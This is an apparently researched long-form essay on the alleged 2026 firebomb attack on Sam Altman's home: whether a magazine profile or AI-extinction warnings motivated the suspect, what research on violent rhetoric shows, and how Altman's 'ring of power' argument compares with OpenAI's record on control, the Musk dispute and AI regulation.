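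Thezvi had wanted PauseAI to think harder about its language. He thought its claim to be the "peaceful path" that prevents such attacks risked inflaming things for little gain. In its first statement, the group had argued that without organised movements there would be "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone". That is a reasonable prediction, but a hostile reader could take it as a threat. In its follow-up, the group makes the same case more gently, saying that some people have lost faith in democracy and that it offers them hope.

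Warnings from inside the industry also continued. When Abrams appealed for less apocalyptic language in July, she cited as one example a recent blog post in which Anthropic called for slower AI development worldwide to avoid "humans losing control over AI systems".

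## Did the profile, or heated language about AI, lead to the attack?

People arguing about the cause of the attack often treated three separate claims as one: that the New Yorker profile prompted it, that warnings about human extinction did, and that heated language of any kind makes violence likelier. The dates are strong evidence against the first claim. The accused man's alleged writings make it likely that extinction warnings shaped his thinking. Research on heated language mostly measures survey answers rather than violent acts, so it is limited evidence about an attack on someone's home.

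### The profile and the dates

Daniel Moreno-Gama was apparently in San Francisco on the day the profile came out. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) says he checked into a hotel there on 6 April, according to records that the San Francisco Chronicle obtained. The earlier dates in the table come from Goldman; Longview Investigations, whose reporters interviewed Moreno-Gama for the podcast series *The Last Invention*; and The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026).

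| Date | Moreno-Gama, as reported or alleged | The profile and the post |
|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2025 | Writes on PauseAI's server that "it's time to actually act" | Profile unpublished |
| Late January 2026 | Gives Longview Investigations an interview | Profile unpublished |
| January to March | Publishes six long essays on Substack | Profile unpublished |
| 6 April | Checks into a San Francisco hotel | The New Yorker publishes the profile |
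| 8 April | Spends the night in Redding, in northern California | |
| 9 April | Returns to the San Francisco hotel | |
| 10 April | Allegedly attacks Altman's home | Altman publishes his post |

Prosecutors say the suspect came by car. At a bail hearing in May, Assistant District Attorney Heather Trevisan told the judge that he had "planned for weeks" to rent a car, get a gun and drive from Texas to California, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. Houston is about 1,900 miles from San Francisco by road, which takes more than a day to drive without stopping. If he drove from there and checked in on 6 April, he must have left by the 5th, before The New Yorker published its profile.

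If the hotel record and Trevisan's account are both right, the profile cannot have prompted the journey. But Moreno-Gama had four days to read it, and it might have helped him choose a night, or choose Altman over the other people he had allegedly listed. The hotel record also can't show what he meant to do when he arrived. No official has explained his trip to Redding, some 200 miles north, and his plans may have been less settled than Trevisan's summary suggests.

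No public evidence shows that Moreno-Gama read the profile. Villalobos doesn't mention it in her affidavit, and neither the U.S. Department of Justice nor the San Francisco District Attorney mentioned it when announcing the charges. These omissions are weaker evidence than the dates. Villalobos writes that she included only the facts needed to show probable cause, and the FBI had not released the document police found on Moreno-Gama when RealClearMarkets wrote about it on 1 May. That document could mention the profile.

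He also seems to have made up his mind about Altman before the profile came out. According to longform.social, a weak source, his Substack essays had called Altman a pathological liar who was gambling with humanity's future. If that is accurate, his verdict by March was already harsher than the one Farrow and Marantz published in April. Newspapers had been reporting doubts about Altman's candour since the 2023 firing, so older journalism may have contributed to his opinion of Altman, though Altman's post was only about the April profile.

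The dates that have come out since don't support the connection Altman suggested in his post between the profile and the firebomb. The acquaintance who warned him about the profile may still have been right about the danger, because an article can make someone less safe without causing the particular attack that came next.

### What Moreno-Gama allegedly wrote about extinction

The evidence for a link with extinction warnings is much stronger, because it comes from what the accused man allegedly wrote. According to Villalobos, the document police found on the man had three parts. In the first, titled "Your Last Warning", he allegedly stated that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and that if he was going to urge other people to kill, he had to "lead by example". He also allegedly listed names and addresses that appeared to belong to AI executives, board members and investors. The second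 part discussed the risk AI poses to humanity. The third was a letter telling Altman that if he lived, he should take it as a divine sign to redeem himself.

According to the affidavit, he appears to have emailed a similar version of the letter to people at his former college in Texas on the day of the attack. The Department of Justice adds that he asked others to join him. This suggests that he wanted readers to know his reasons, which, as prosecutors describe them, are about AI and the people building it. The letter is also full of personal blame and tells Altman to repent, so he seems to have been worried about more than a dangerous technology.

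His Substack essays express similar views, though more mildly in places. The Decoder quotes one called "A Eulogy for Man", in which he compared the arrival of advanced AI to the conquest of weaker civilisations by stronger ones and blamed "a few insecure men at the top" for choosing it. He then praised two figures, the Warrior and the Martyr, and described the Warrior as someone who would die for his ideas and was "willing to kill". In the quoted passages he placed this figure in wars and named no target, and essays about heroic sacrifice are common. Still, he ended with what sounds very much like a farewell, hoping to see his readers again "in a different life".

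On PauseAI's public server on Discord, a chat platform, he called himself "Butlerian Jihadist", after a war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'* quotes him calling the course of AI development "a race to the grave". His full message of 3 December was "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." That could mean joining a protest, but according to The Decoder, a moderator still warned him that calls for violence would get him banned.

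He was more open elsewhere. On the online forum of Stop AI, a separate group that has used civil disobedience against OpenAI, he introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Goldman reports that, according to Stop AI, he got a firm yes and never took part again. A Longview Investigations reporter saw a post in which he asked this question and messaged him to ask what he meant. He replied that he was interested in "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs". Luigi Mangione is accused of shooting dead the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in December 2024.

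That reply suggests an influence unrelated to AI. Mangione became a hero to some people online, and RealClearMarkets quotes Moreno-Gama as finding it "interesting" that so many had been able to excuse the killing. Extinction warnings could have given him a reason to fear AI companies, but Yudkowsky and other well-known people who give those warnings reject attacks on executives. The Mangione case gave him an example of someone who won admirers for allegedly attacking one.

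Longview Investigations describes him as believing that the time had come to use violence to stop AGI. But RealClearMarkets reports that he also said in the podcast interview that "we need to exhaust all our peaceful means" first. Newsday (2026) quotes his lawyer, Diamond Ward, making the much stronger claim that he "has been publicly advocating for peaceful measures" against the danger of AI. He did advocate them in the podcast remark, but as a stage that might come to an end.

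### How far the warnings explain the attack

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, has made the most sustained case that extinction warnings led to the attack. On 11 April she called Moreno-Gama "an active PauseAI member", in a post that longform.social reproduces. She told Goldman that apocalyptic language can radicalise "young, anxious followers, looking for purpose" even when nobody calls for violence. She said it shouldn't be surprising that someone takes extreme action when well-known people keep insisting that extinction is imminent.

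PauseAI disputes that he was a member. It says that he posted 34 messages in about two years, none of them an explicit call to violence, and that he attended no events and joined no campaigns. Its moderators flagged one message as ambiguous. After the attack, a moderator began deleting his messages, as the group normally does when it bans someone, but stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might want them. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US told Goldman that the group had "no reason to think that this person had much to do with us".

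PauseAI has the stronger argument about membership, since anyone could join the server and he posted only 34 messages in two years. But Weiss-Blatt's main argument doesn't depend on whether he was a member. A person can take an idea from a book or a stranger's post and act on it alone, and the group's good moderation doesn't answer the charge that the idea itself is dangerous.

Goldman also cites the case of Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that Kirchner had threatened to murder people at the company's offices. He had allegedly assaulted one of Stop AI's leaders in a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He then disappeared, and was still missing when Goldman wrote in April. The movement is fairly small, so two alleged cases in five months ought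 to worry the people in it.

However, a great many people have heard the warning that AI might kill everyone. It has appeared in a widely read book, in Senate testimony and in a statement signed by the heads of the leading AI companies. If hearing it were close to enough to make a person violent, there would have been far more than two cases. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of groups that campaign about AI. He also said that ignoring people's concerns can feed resentment and, at the margins, extreme behaviour.

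A cause doesn't have to be enough on its own, though. If Moreno-Gama wrote what prosecutors say he wrote, it is hard to see why he would have chosen Altman and a list of AI executives unless he believed that AI threatened everyone. Without that belief, he might have taken up another issue and attacked somebody else, or nobody. So the warnings, as he understood them, very probably explain the choice of target, but there is much less evidence that they explain his alleged willingness to kill.

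He also seems to have been reading people who build AI as well as people who want to stop it. RealClearMarkets argues that his writing echoed Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, by borrowing the phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and citing Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". The article attributes these borrowings to the seized document but also says the FBI had not released it, so they more likely come from the Substack essays.

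### The court case and the defence's account

The defence instead attributes the attack to mental illness. On 14 April, after Moreno-Gama's first court appearance, Ward said he had been having "an acute mental health crisis". She called the case overcharged and "a property crime at best", as Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) reports. By July she was saying that he had had acute psychosis, a state in which a person loses touch with reality, and was now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

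At the bail hearing, Ward described an ordinary 20-year-old who had gone to community college, worked at a pizzeria and had no criminal record before his mental health declined. She said he had sought help, had been seeing a psychiatrist since February and had more than one diagnosis. Trevisan complained that the defence had blacked out most of a doctor's report before handing it over. Ward answered that prosecutors weren't entitled to more until 30 days before trial. The defence says he was psychotic, but very little of the medical evidence is public.

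Judge Kenneth Wine refused to release Moreno-Gama. Wine accepted that Moreno-Gama might be "seriously mentally ill" but found clear and convincing evidence that he was a danger to the public, citing the "lengthy" time he had spent preparing. People with psychosis can plan methodically for weeks, so the preparation does not rule out serious mental illness.

Illness and ideas are hard to separate here, because fear of extinction from AI isn't in itself a delusion, and many healthy, well-informed people share it. The defendant joined PauseAI's server in 2024 and asked about violence on Stop AI's forum before he began seeing the psychiatrist in February, although symptoms often start well before treatment. Without medical evidence, any explanation is a guess, but a reasonable one is that he took the fear from what he read and that illness, if the defence is right about it, weakened whatever would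 normally have kept him from acting on it.

Both sides have legal reasons to prefer their own account of Moreno-Gama's motive. Craig Missakian, the United States Attorney in San Francisco, said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama meant to change public policy or coerce officials. In June, Maxwell reported that the defence lawyers were seeking mental-health diversion, under which a California judge can send a defendant to treatment instead of trial and later dismiss the charges. The judge has to consider whether the disorder was a significant factor in the offence. In July the court heard that Moreno-Gama had a qualifying diagnosis, but the defence told reporters it wasn't pursuing diversion for now.

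The state has charged Moreno-Gama with eleven felonies, eight over the house and three over OpenAI's headquarters. The most serious are two counts of attempted murder. He pleaded not guilty on 5 May. He also faces two federal charges. Attempting to destroy property with explosives carries 5 to 20 years in prison, and possessing an unregistered firearm carries up to 10. As of 8 July he was still in custody, and the judge had set a preliminary hearing in the state case for 19 August after he asked for more time. At a preliminary hearing, a judge decides only whether there is enough evidence for a trial.

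According to Maxwell, investigators were also trying in June to identify a possible co-conspirator, a young woman who had phoned his hotel on 8 April to ask for a late checkout on his behalf. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, since a friend who knew nothing could have made it. If she was involved, the account of him as a solitary young man acting on what he had read would need to be revised.

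### What experiments on violent language measure

The claim that heated language makes violence more likely could be true even if Moreno-Gama had never read anything about AI, and researchers have tested parts of it directly. Nathan Kalmoe, an American political scientist, ran two survey experiments for *Fueling the Fire* (2014). Some participants read political messages containing mild violent metaphors, such as politicians "fighting" for a cause, and others read versions in neutral words. Kalmoe then asked how much they supported violence against political leaders. The metaphors increased support among people with aggressive personalities, especially young adults.

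This is evidence that wording can matter, and more for some people than for others. But it fits the April disputes poorly. The profile is an account of what colleagues said about a chief executive, and "everyone dies" is a literal prediction about a technology, so neither is a metaphor of combat. Kalmoe's result applies better to talk of a war on AI companies, or to calling opponents murderers, though he didn't test those phrases.

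Survey answers about violence are also unreliable. Earlier surveys had found that between 8% and 40% of Americans supported political violence. In *Current research overstates American support for political violence*, Westwood, Grimmer, Tyler and colleagues (2022) ran four survey experiments with 4,904 people and showed that much of this reported support came from vague questions and from inattentive people who clicked more or less at random. With clearer questions and attentive respondents, the median estimate fell from 18.5% to 2.9%. Inattention had also made the links between support for violence and other traits look about four times as strong, which is a reason to be careful with any study that relies on such questions.

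Even 2.9% of American adults is more than seven million people, far more than the number who carry out a political attack in a year. If a heated message raised the figure from 3% to 4%, over two million more people would say they approve of violence. There might still be no additional attackers, because nearly everyone who gives that answer will never act on it. Any additional attackers would also be far too few for a survey experiment to detect.

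Researchers at GNET, a network that studies extremism and technology, write that resistance from other people helps explain why so few move from opinion to action. They worry that chatbots supply less of this resistance than people do. A PauseAI moderator did warn Moreno-Gama, and Stop AI told him that talk of violence would get him banned. Those replies kept such talk off the groups' forums, which was plainly better than welcoming it, but they also left him with fewer people who might have argued him out of violence.

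There is also some evidence that people's support for violence depends partly on what they believe about the other side. Mernyk, Pink, Druckman and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans' support for partisan violence*, found that Democrats and Republicans greatly overestimated how much their rivals supported violence. A short correction reduced people's own support by 34%. If arguments about AI work the same way, telling the public that everyone who fears extinction secretly wants violence could also do some harm. Nobody has shown that they do, and this study too measured opinions, not attacks.

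Work prompted by the April attack has so far been mostly theoretical. *Beyond Misuse* (2026), an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, builds on Lubrano's division of anti-technology grievances into three kinds: material ones such as lost jobs, a loss of meaning or identity, and fear that technology threatens humanity's existence. The article adds an "accountability gap". When an automated system takes away someone's job or benefits, no single person seems to have made the decision, so they may direct their anger at whoever is most visible. The article suggests that targets could range from AI executives to local politicians who approve data centres.

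That idea fits the choice of Altman even without the profile, since he is probably the best-known person in AI. It fits the alleged motive less well, because Moreno-Gama apparently had no trouble finding someone to blame. He thought a few men at the top had chosen to build the technology. *Beyond Misuse* does not test hypotheses or forecast how often such violence will happen. It puts more weight on real grievances, and on people's sense that they have no lawful way to get them addressed, than on anyone's choice of words. It also warns that treating opposition to AI as a security threat would probably make violence more likely.

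### "Stochastic terrorism" and a single case

People who call speech "stochastic terrorism" are claiming that hostile talk makes an attack by somebody likely, and accusing the speaker of sharing responsibility for the attack. When people applied the term to the profile, the X user Tenobrus rejected it as unfalsifiable, objecting to both the claim and the accusation.

The claim that the profile or heated language made an attack more likely is hard to test with one attack. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that there would be one attack a year on average without a certain kind of message and two with it. If attacks happen independently of one another, the chance of exactly one attack in a given year is about 37% without the message and 27% with it. Seeing one attack that year would therefore be slight evidence that the message had no effect, even if it had doubled the average. Telling the two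 cases apart takes data from many years or many places.

The same numbers are of little use for explaining an individual attack. If the message doubles the rate, about half of the attacks would have happened anyway, and the average doesn't show which ones. Investigators can narrow this down by finding out what an attacker read and when, as the hotel record has done for the profile, but they can't test whether he would have attacked without the extinction warnings.

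Tenobrus is therefore right about how people usually use the phrase. After an attack, anyone can point to harsh words that came before it, and if no attack follows, they can say the danger was only a probability, so the accusation fits every outcome and is uninformative. A more careful version could be tested if a researcher specified in advance which kind of speech counts, then checked whether threats and attacks become more frequent where more people hear it. The Princeton project that recorded at least six cases of threats or harassment against local officials in a year has begun to collect that kind of data on AI, but six cases are far too few to work with.

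It is just as hard to show that activist groups reduce violence, because no one can count the attacks they have prevented. PauseAI believes that organised protest stops desperate people from acting alone. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that nonviolent organising matters more after the attack because it will "give people something other than violence to do". The idea is sensible and may well have worked for somebody, but if the charges against Moreno-Gama are true, two such groups did not stop him.

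## The "ring of power" argument and OpenAI's record on sharing power

In his post, Altman blamed the feuds in his industry on the wish to control AGI, which he compared to Tolkien's ring, and he concluded that nobody should have that control. Readers can compare this conclusion with OpenAI's record, including founders' emails that Musk's lawsuit made public, Altman's testimony about the company's early years, and the positions OpenAI has taken on several AI laws.

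### The argument in steps

The passage is only a few sentences long, and Altman left readers to fill in some of the links. Spelled out, it goes roughly like this:

1. Someone who becomes convinced that AGI is possible can't go back to ignoring it.
2. Such people come to want to be the one who controls it, and the wish overrides their other judgements.
3. That wish explains why the AI companies and their founders keep fighting.
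4. The way out is for nobody to have that control, which means giving individuals the technology and keeping democratic government in charge.

The second step holds only for some people. Eliezer Yudkowsky has taken AGI seriously for longer than almost anyone, but he wants governments to stop everyone from building superintelligence.

But there is good evidence that the wish exists, some of it from Altman. In May 2015, months before OpenAI was announced, he wrote to Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message from the court record. Two years later Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's other leading founders, wrote that Musk feared an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and that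 they did too. These men wanted to build AGI partly to stop someone else from controlling it, which is close to what Altman described in 2026.

The third step attributes too much to a shared desire for AGI. The old board said its quarrel with Altman was about his candour, and Microsoft's complaints are about contracts. If the desire for AGI explains every dispute, nobody needs to ask who was right in any of them, which suits Altman because he was a party to several.

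### Where Tolkien's story fits

In *The Lord of the Rings*, the Dark Lord Sauron forged the corrupting ring in a volcano. His enemies can't safely use it, so a hobbit named Frodo carries it back to the volcano, where it melts.

Altman's comparison best fits the character Boromir, a brave soldier who wants to use the ring to defend his city and tries to take it from Frodo by force. He reasons that a dangerous enemy may get this power, so decent people should get it first, much as OpenAI's founders reasoned about Google.

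The ending of Tolkien's story fits Altman's analogy less well. Tolkien's heroes destroy the ring because somebody would otherwise pick it up, whereas Altman wants to share AI widely and leave the ring unclaimed. His ring is the ambition to control AGI, which can't be physically destroyed. People will presumably go on wanting that control for as long as anyone can have it, so "for no one to have the ring" has to mean making it impossible for anyone to have it. Even Frodo fails at the last moment and claims the ring for himself, and it is destroyed only because Gollum bites it off his hand and slips into the fire. A chief executive who takes the story seriously shouldn't rely on his own good intentions, and should want outsiders to be able to overrule him.

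Chris Anderson had already raised the comparison while interviewing Altman at the TED conference in 2025. He showed a picture of the ring and cited Musk's claim that it had corrupted Altman, adding that the same might be true of Musk. Altman asked for examples. Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes as thezvi, supplied eight in *OpenAI 13 Altman at TED and OpenAI cutting corners on safety*. One was that Altman had said for years that the board's power to fire him was important, then led a rebellion when the board used it. A commenter thought most of the list was hard but ordinary strategy, and that it left out something worse, the non-disparagement clauses that let OpenAI withhold equity it had already paid to staff.

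Altman told Anderson that he wasn't the same person and that such change is gradual, but that he didn't feel different. Anyone might say this after ten years, whether or not the ring had corrupted them. In the post a year later, he applied Musk's accusation against him to the whole industry.

### If everyone has superintelligence

Thezvi agrees with Altman that no person or small group should control superintelligence, but objects to the remedy of sharing it widely. Even if researchers solved every technical problem and everybody had an AI that did what they wanted, he argues, people who insisted on making their own decisions would lose out to those who let a far more capable AI decide. People would gradually hand over more decisions, either to keep up or because the AI persuaded them to, until they decided almost nothing, even though they still owned the AIs. "Humanity is disempowered, and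 likely soon dead," he writes. He thinks a safe path requires an alternative to both concentrating control and simply sharing it, and that nobody yet knows what that alternative is.

A reader of *OpenAI email archives*, a collection of the court emails on LessWrong, raised a related worry that giving each person an exclusively loyal servant doesn't guarantee a good result for everyone. The reader argued that the owners' aims will clash and power could quickly become concentrated again.

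Altman had offered part of an answer in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. He proposed first solving alignment, so that AI acts on what people "collectively really want over the long-term", and then making superintelligence cheap and keeping it from being "too concentrated with any person, company, or country". Users would have a lot of freedom "within broad bounds society has to decide on". Those bounds could include limits on handing decisions to machines. Societies sometimes halt competition that hurts everyone involved, for instance by limiting working hours.

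However, the bounds would have to hold in every country where a competitor could gain by ignoring them, and Altman said only that the world should start discussing what they are. He also argued that the alternative is worse, writing in *Three Observations*, a February 2025 post, that the other likely path was authoritarian governments using AI to control people through mass surveillance. That is a strong reason to prefer sharing to hoarding, but it doesn't show that sharing is safe.

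If thezvi is even partly right, Altman's first remedy can't work without his second, because only a collective authority could stop individuals and companies from competing until they lose control. In that case, OpenAI's conduct toward lawmakers matters more than how many people use its products.

### A company in the race

OpenAI is competing with other companies to build AGI, so Altman can't easily avoid the dynamic he describes. Thezvi thinks Altman essentially agrees with his most severe critics that he shouldn't develop and release superintelligence on his own authority, but differs from them in believing that the public should want him to proceed.

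PC Gamer asked why an unelected leader should be a "stakeholder" at all if the aim is to democratise AI. A fair answer is that democracies also listen to unions and churches, whose leaders the public didn't elect, and that legislators who ignored the people building AI would write poor laws. The problem arises when one stakeholder has so much more money and information than the rest that legislators start deferring to it.

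Altman's best defence is still the argument he gave Musk in 2015, that if somebody is going to build AGI anyway, a careful company that intends to share it is better than the alternatives. He may be right, but any company that believes it is careful can make the same argument and conclude that it should keep building.

*Built for broad benefit* sets out OpenAI's plans to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI" and to build an automated AI researcher. It forecasts that by March 2028 AI may be doing a significant fraction of the company's research, help that OpenAI says it needs to make enough progress on alignment. The two plans would distribute power very differently. Personal assistants would make a billion people each more capable, but a company with an automated research staff could improve its models faster than any of those people could respond.

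Sharing a model can even be a way of keeping power. In October 2022 Altman emailed OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do it soon, before the rival developer Stability or someone else did. He expected the release to "discourage others from releasing similarly-powerful models" and to make it harder for newcomers to raise money. The email emerged in the Musk trial, and Willison posted the passage in July 2026.

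People who downloaded such a model would have gained something OpenAI couldn't take back. But Altman recommended the release to his board partly so that OpenAI would have fewer competitors. He wrote the email more than three years before the post and may have changed his mind, but it shows why OpenAI's willingness to share its technology is weak evidence that it wants power to be widely shared.

### The 2017 fight over control

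In the post Altman said he was proud of refusing Musk unilateral control of OpenAI. The emails mostly support him.

In 2017 the founders realised they would need billions of dollars for computing power, and they agreed with Musk that the next step was a for-profit company. OpenAI alleges in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024) that Musk then demanded majority equity, "absolute control" and the job of chief executive. Shivon Zilis, a go-between, wrote that Musk sounded fairly non-negotiable on owning between 50% and 60%. OpenAI adds in *The truth Elon left out* that Musk said he needed full control because he had been burned by not having it.

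Musk's own email from that September is more qualified. He wanted the right to appoint four directors, against three for the other founders, and wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He pictured a board of 12 or perhaps 16 members. With 16, his four seats would give him 25% of the votes.

Musk's four appointees would have been a majority on a board of seven but not on a board of sixteen, so the fairness of Altman's phrase "unilateral control" depends on whether the board would really have grown. Under Musk's terms, adding a director required the agreement of all but one of the existing directors, so any two of his appointees could have kept the board small. Musk may have fully intended to let it grow, but he would have controlled that decision.

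On 20 September Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email called "Honest Thoughts", signed by him and Brockman. They told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he didn't want such control, but had shown them during the negotiation that it was extremely important to him. He had also said he hated being chief executive but needed the title so that everyone would know he was in charge.

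They also had doubts about Altman, writing that they hadn't been able to fully trust his judgements because they didn't understand his "cost function", an engineer's term for what someone is trying to optimise. They didn't see why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and said his stated reasons had changed. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?", and wanted to know how it connected to his political goals.

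Altman's best evidence is in the same email from Sutskever and Brockman. They admitted that they had been ready to sweep the question of long-term control "under the rug" while "Sam stood his ground". They wrote this at the time, to both Musk and Altman, and criticised Altman in the same message, so they had little reason to flatter him. Sutskever later helped to fire him. OpenAI's commentary on the email quotes only the warnings to Musk, although the full text is printed below it. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reported the doubts about both men.

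Musk replied that he'd had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying or to remaining a nonprofit. Altman answered that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" According to notes that a reader quotes from *OpenAI email archives*, he had privately lost a lot of trust in Sutskever and Brockman, found their messages inconsistent and at times childish, and wanted ten days away to work out how far he could trust them. The reader thought Altman was making himself the victim after colleagues had raised a legitimate concern. That is possible, but he had also just learned that his partners had been hiding their doubts about him.

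Musk left in early 2018, and the next year OpenAI set up a for-profit company under its nonprofit. Altman, who had stopped Musk from getting control, became its CEO, the title his colleagues had asked him about. This is equally consistent with believing that no one should have the ring and with wanting the job. The 2023 firing is a better test, because the board used its power to remove him and he fought successfully to come back.

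### Musk v. Altman

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning OpenAI, a charity he had given $38 million, into a business without his knowledge. The trial opened in Oakland, California, about two weeks after Altman published the post.

Altman repeated the post's theme on the witness stand on 12 May. According to Fortune (2026), he said the founders had started OpenAI partly because they believed that AGI couldn't be "under the control of any one person", however good that person's intentions. Fortune also notes that Altman and Musk had both competed to be chief executive. Altman recalled a "hair-raising" moment when his co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, and Musk suggested that it might pass to his children. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that Musk had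 said he wanted control only in the early days but wouldn't sign a contract saying so. This is one side's memory of a conversation almost nine years earlier. If it is accurate, it answers the main question that Musk's board proposal leaves open.

On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had filed too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that their verdict was advisory and that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* reports that the case ended before jurors could consider whether the founders had misused Musk's donations or broken promises to him. The jury therefore did not decide whose account was right, and Altman can't cite its verdict as a finding that OpenAI was faithful to its original purpose.

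Musk's lead lawyer, Marc Toberoff, responded with one word, "Appeal", though his legal team told the court that it hadn't decided how to proceed. The verdict removed an obstacle to OpenAI going public at a target valuation of $1 trillion, according to IBTimes UK's *Jury Throws Out Musk's OpenAI Lawsuit in Under Two Hours*.

A listing would spread ownership among many more people, but it would bring a problem that Sutskever and Brockman identified in 2017. They didn't want Tesla, Musk's car company, to buy a chip maker on OpenAI's behalf because Tesla had a duty to maximise its shareholders' returns, which was "not aligned with OpenAI's mission". The comparison is inexact because OpenAI, unlike Tesla, still has a nonprofit attached to it, but a listed OpenAI would have public shareholders with similar expectations.

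### OpenAI and AI laws

Altman wanted AI to empower individuals from the start, but his early plan for governing it was undemocratic. In June 2015 he proposed to Musk that a foundation should own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Where it wasn't obvious what that meant, "the 5 of us would decide": Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, and the technology billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. A month earlier, he had promised that the project would "aggressively support all regulation".

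By 2026 Altman was writing that it wasn't right for "a few AI labs" to make the most consequential decisions about the future, which is a big improvement on having five rich men make them. But OpenAI has moved in the opposite direction on regulation.

Platformer gives four examples. OpenAI lobbied against California's SB 1047, a bill to set safety standards for the companies building the most advanced models, and the governor vetoed it. OpenAI also lobbied the European Union to weaken the AI Act, its main AI law. It had a sheriff deliver a subpoena to the home of a nonprofit advocate for SB 53, a California bill that requires AI companies to be more open about what they do. And it backed an Illinois bill that would protect AI companies from liability for serious harm caused with their models, as long as the companies hadn't caused it "recklessly or intentionally" and had published safety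 reports.

Platformer's Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, concludes that OpenAI has fought regulation "at every turn". His examples support this to varying degrees. The subpoena was part of an inquiry into whether Musk was directing or influencing OpenAI's critics, so it isn't evidence of what the company wanted SB 53 to require, though having a sheriff come to the door could well discourage other advocates. On SB 1047, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued in a public letter in August 2024 that rules for the most advanced AI should come from the federal government. Many people who want strict rules would also prefer one national law to fifty state ones. But Kwon's argument is only as credible as OpenAI's support for a national law, and in Mowshowitz's view the company's 2025 federal policy proposals sought protection from regulation.

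The Illinois bill is harder to reconcile with the post. Ordinarily, an injured person can sue a company for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. Recklessness is harder to prove, because the company must have known of a serious risk and ignored it. Under the terms Newton describes, a company that had published its reports would be liable for recklessness but not for negligence. The reports would be useful, but the bill would take such negligence cases away from the courts, which are also part of the democratic system that Altman wants to keep "in charge".

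All this lobbying is legal, and Newton grants that OpenAI is to some extent "working within the democratic process". A company is entitled to oppose a law it considers bad. Altman set a higher standard when he wrote that the democratic process should remain "more powerful than companies". A company could meet that standard by supporting at least some rules that put it at a disadvantage, but none of Platformer's examples shows OpenAI doing this.

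Brockman has also donated to Leading the Future, a political committee that supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI. He gave his own money, so the donation doesn't establish OpenAI's position, but he is the company's president. In January 2018 he wrote to Musk that OpenAI's "biggest tool is the moral high ground", and that one way to keep it was to give government "trusted, unbiased policy advice". Funding candidates is a different way to influence government, and few people can afford to do it on that scale.

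### Offers and commitments since April

OpenAI has a better record on giving people access. It offers a free version of ChatGPT, and Altman wrote in 2025 that hundreds of millions of people relied on ChatGPT every day. This access helps people who could never afford a tutor or a lawyer, but it gives them no say over what ChatGPT will refuse to do, what it costs or when the company withdraws it.

The proposals in OpenAI's April paper on industrial policy would mostly spread the wealth from AI and would do less to let anyone overrule an AI company.

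Altman went further in the five principles that OpenAI published after the attack. According to ForkLog, he repeated in one of them that access is not enough and that democratic processes should settle the key decisions about AI, rather than the laboratories alone. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* was sceptical, and presented the principles as also justifying OpenAI's business decisions. It also reported that Altman thinks the company may eventually have to trade some empowerment for resilience. His example was GPT-2, an early language model whose weights, the numbers that make it work, OpenAI at first held back as too risky to release. The fears turned out to be exaggerated, but they led the company to release AI in stages.

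That is a sensible trade-off to consider, and GPT-2 is a fair example of how hard it is to judge, but OpenAI made that decision by itself.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI development to slow down. Altman, Hassabis and Musk supported the call, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Altman's support is closer to the spirit of the ring passage than anything OpenAI had done in April. It also resembles what thezvi had argued for in his response to the post, which was that Altman's belief in adaptability ought to lead him to want the ability to pause AI. A slowdown that binds everyone would hurt OpenAI much less than slowing down alone, since its competitors couldn't overtake it. That doesn't make Altman's support insincere, but a binding slowdown is the only kind that the head of a company in a race can easily support, and governments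 would have to enforce it.

So far the American government has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September OpenAI and other companies signed a set of them, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with President Trump. On 3 December the White House said that six companies, including OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

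Outside auditors could give the public its first regular check on AI companies' claims about their own safety. That would be valuable after the WilmerHale review, which produced no written report. But no legislature voted for the accord, and its commitments are voluntary, so a company that dislikes its auditors' findings can withdraw.
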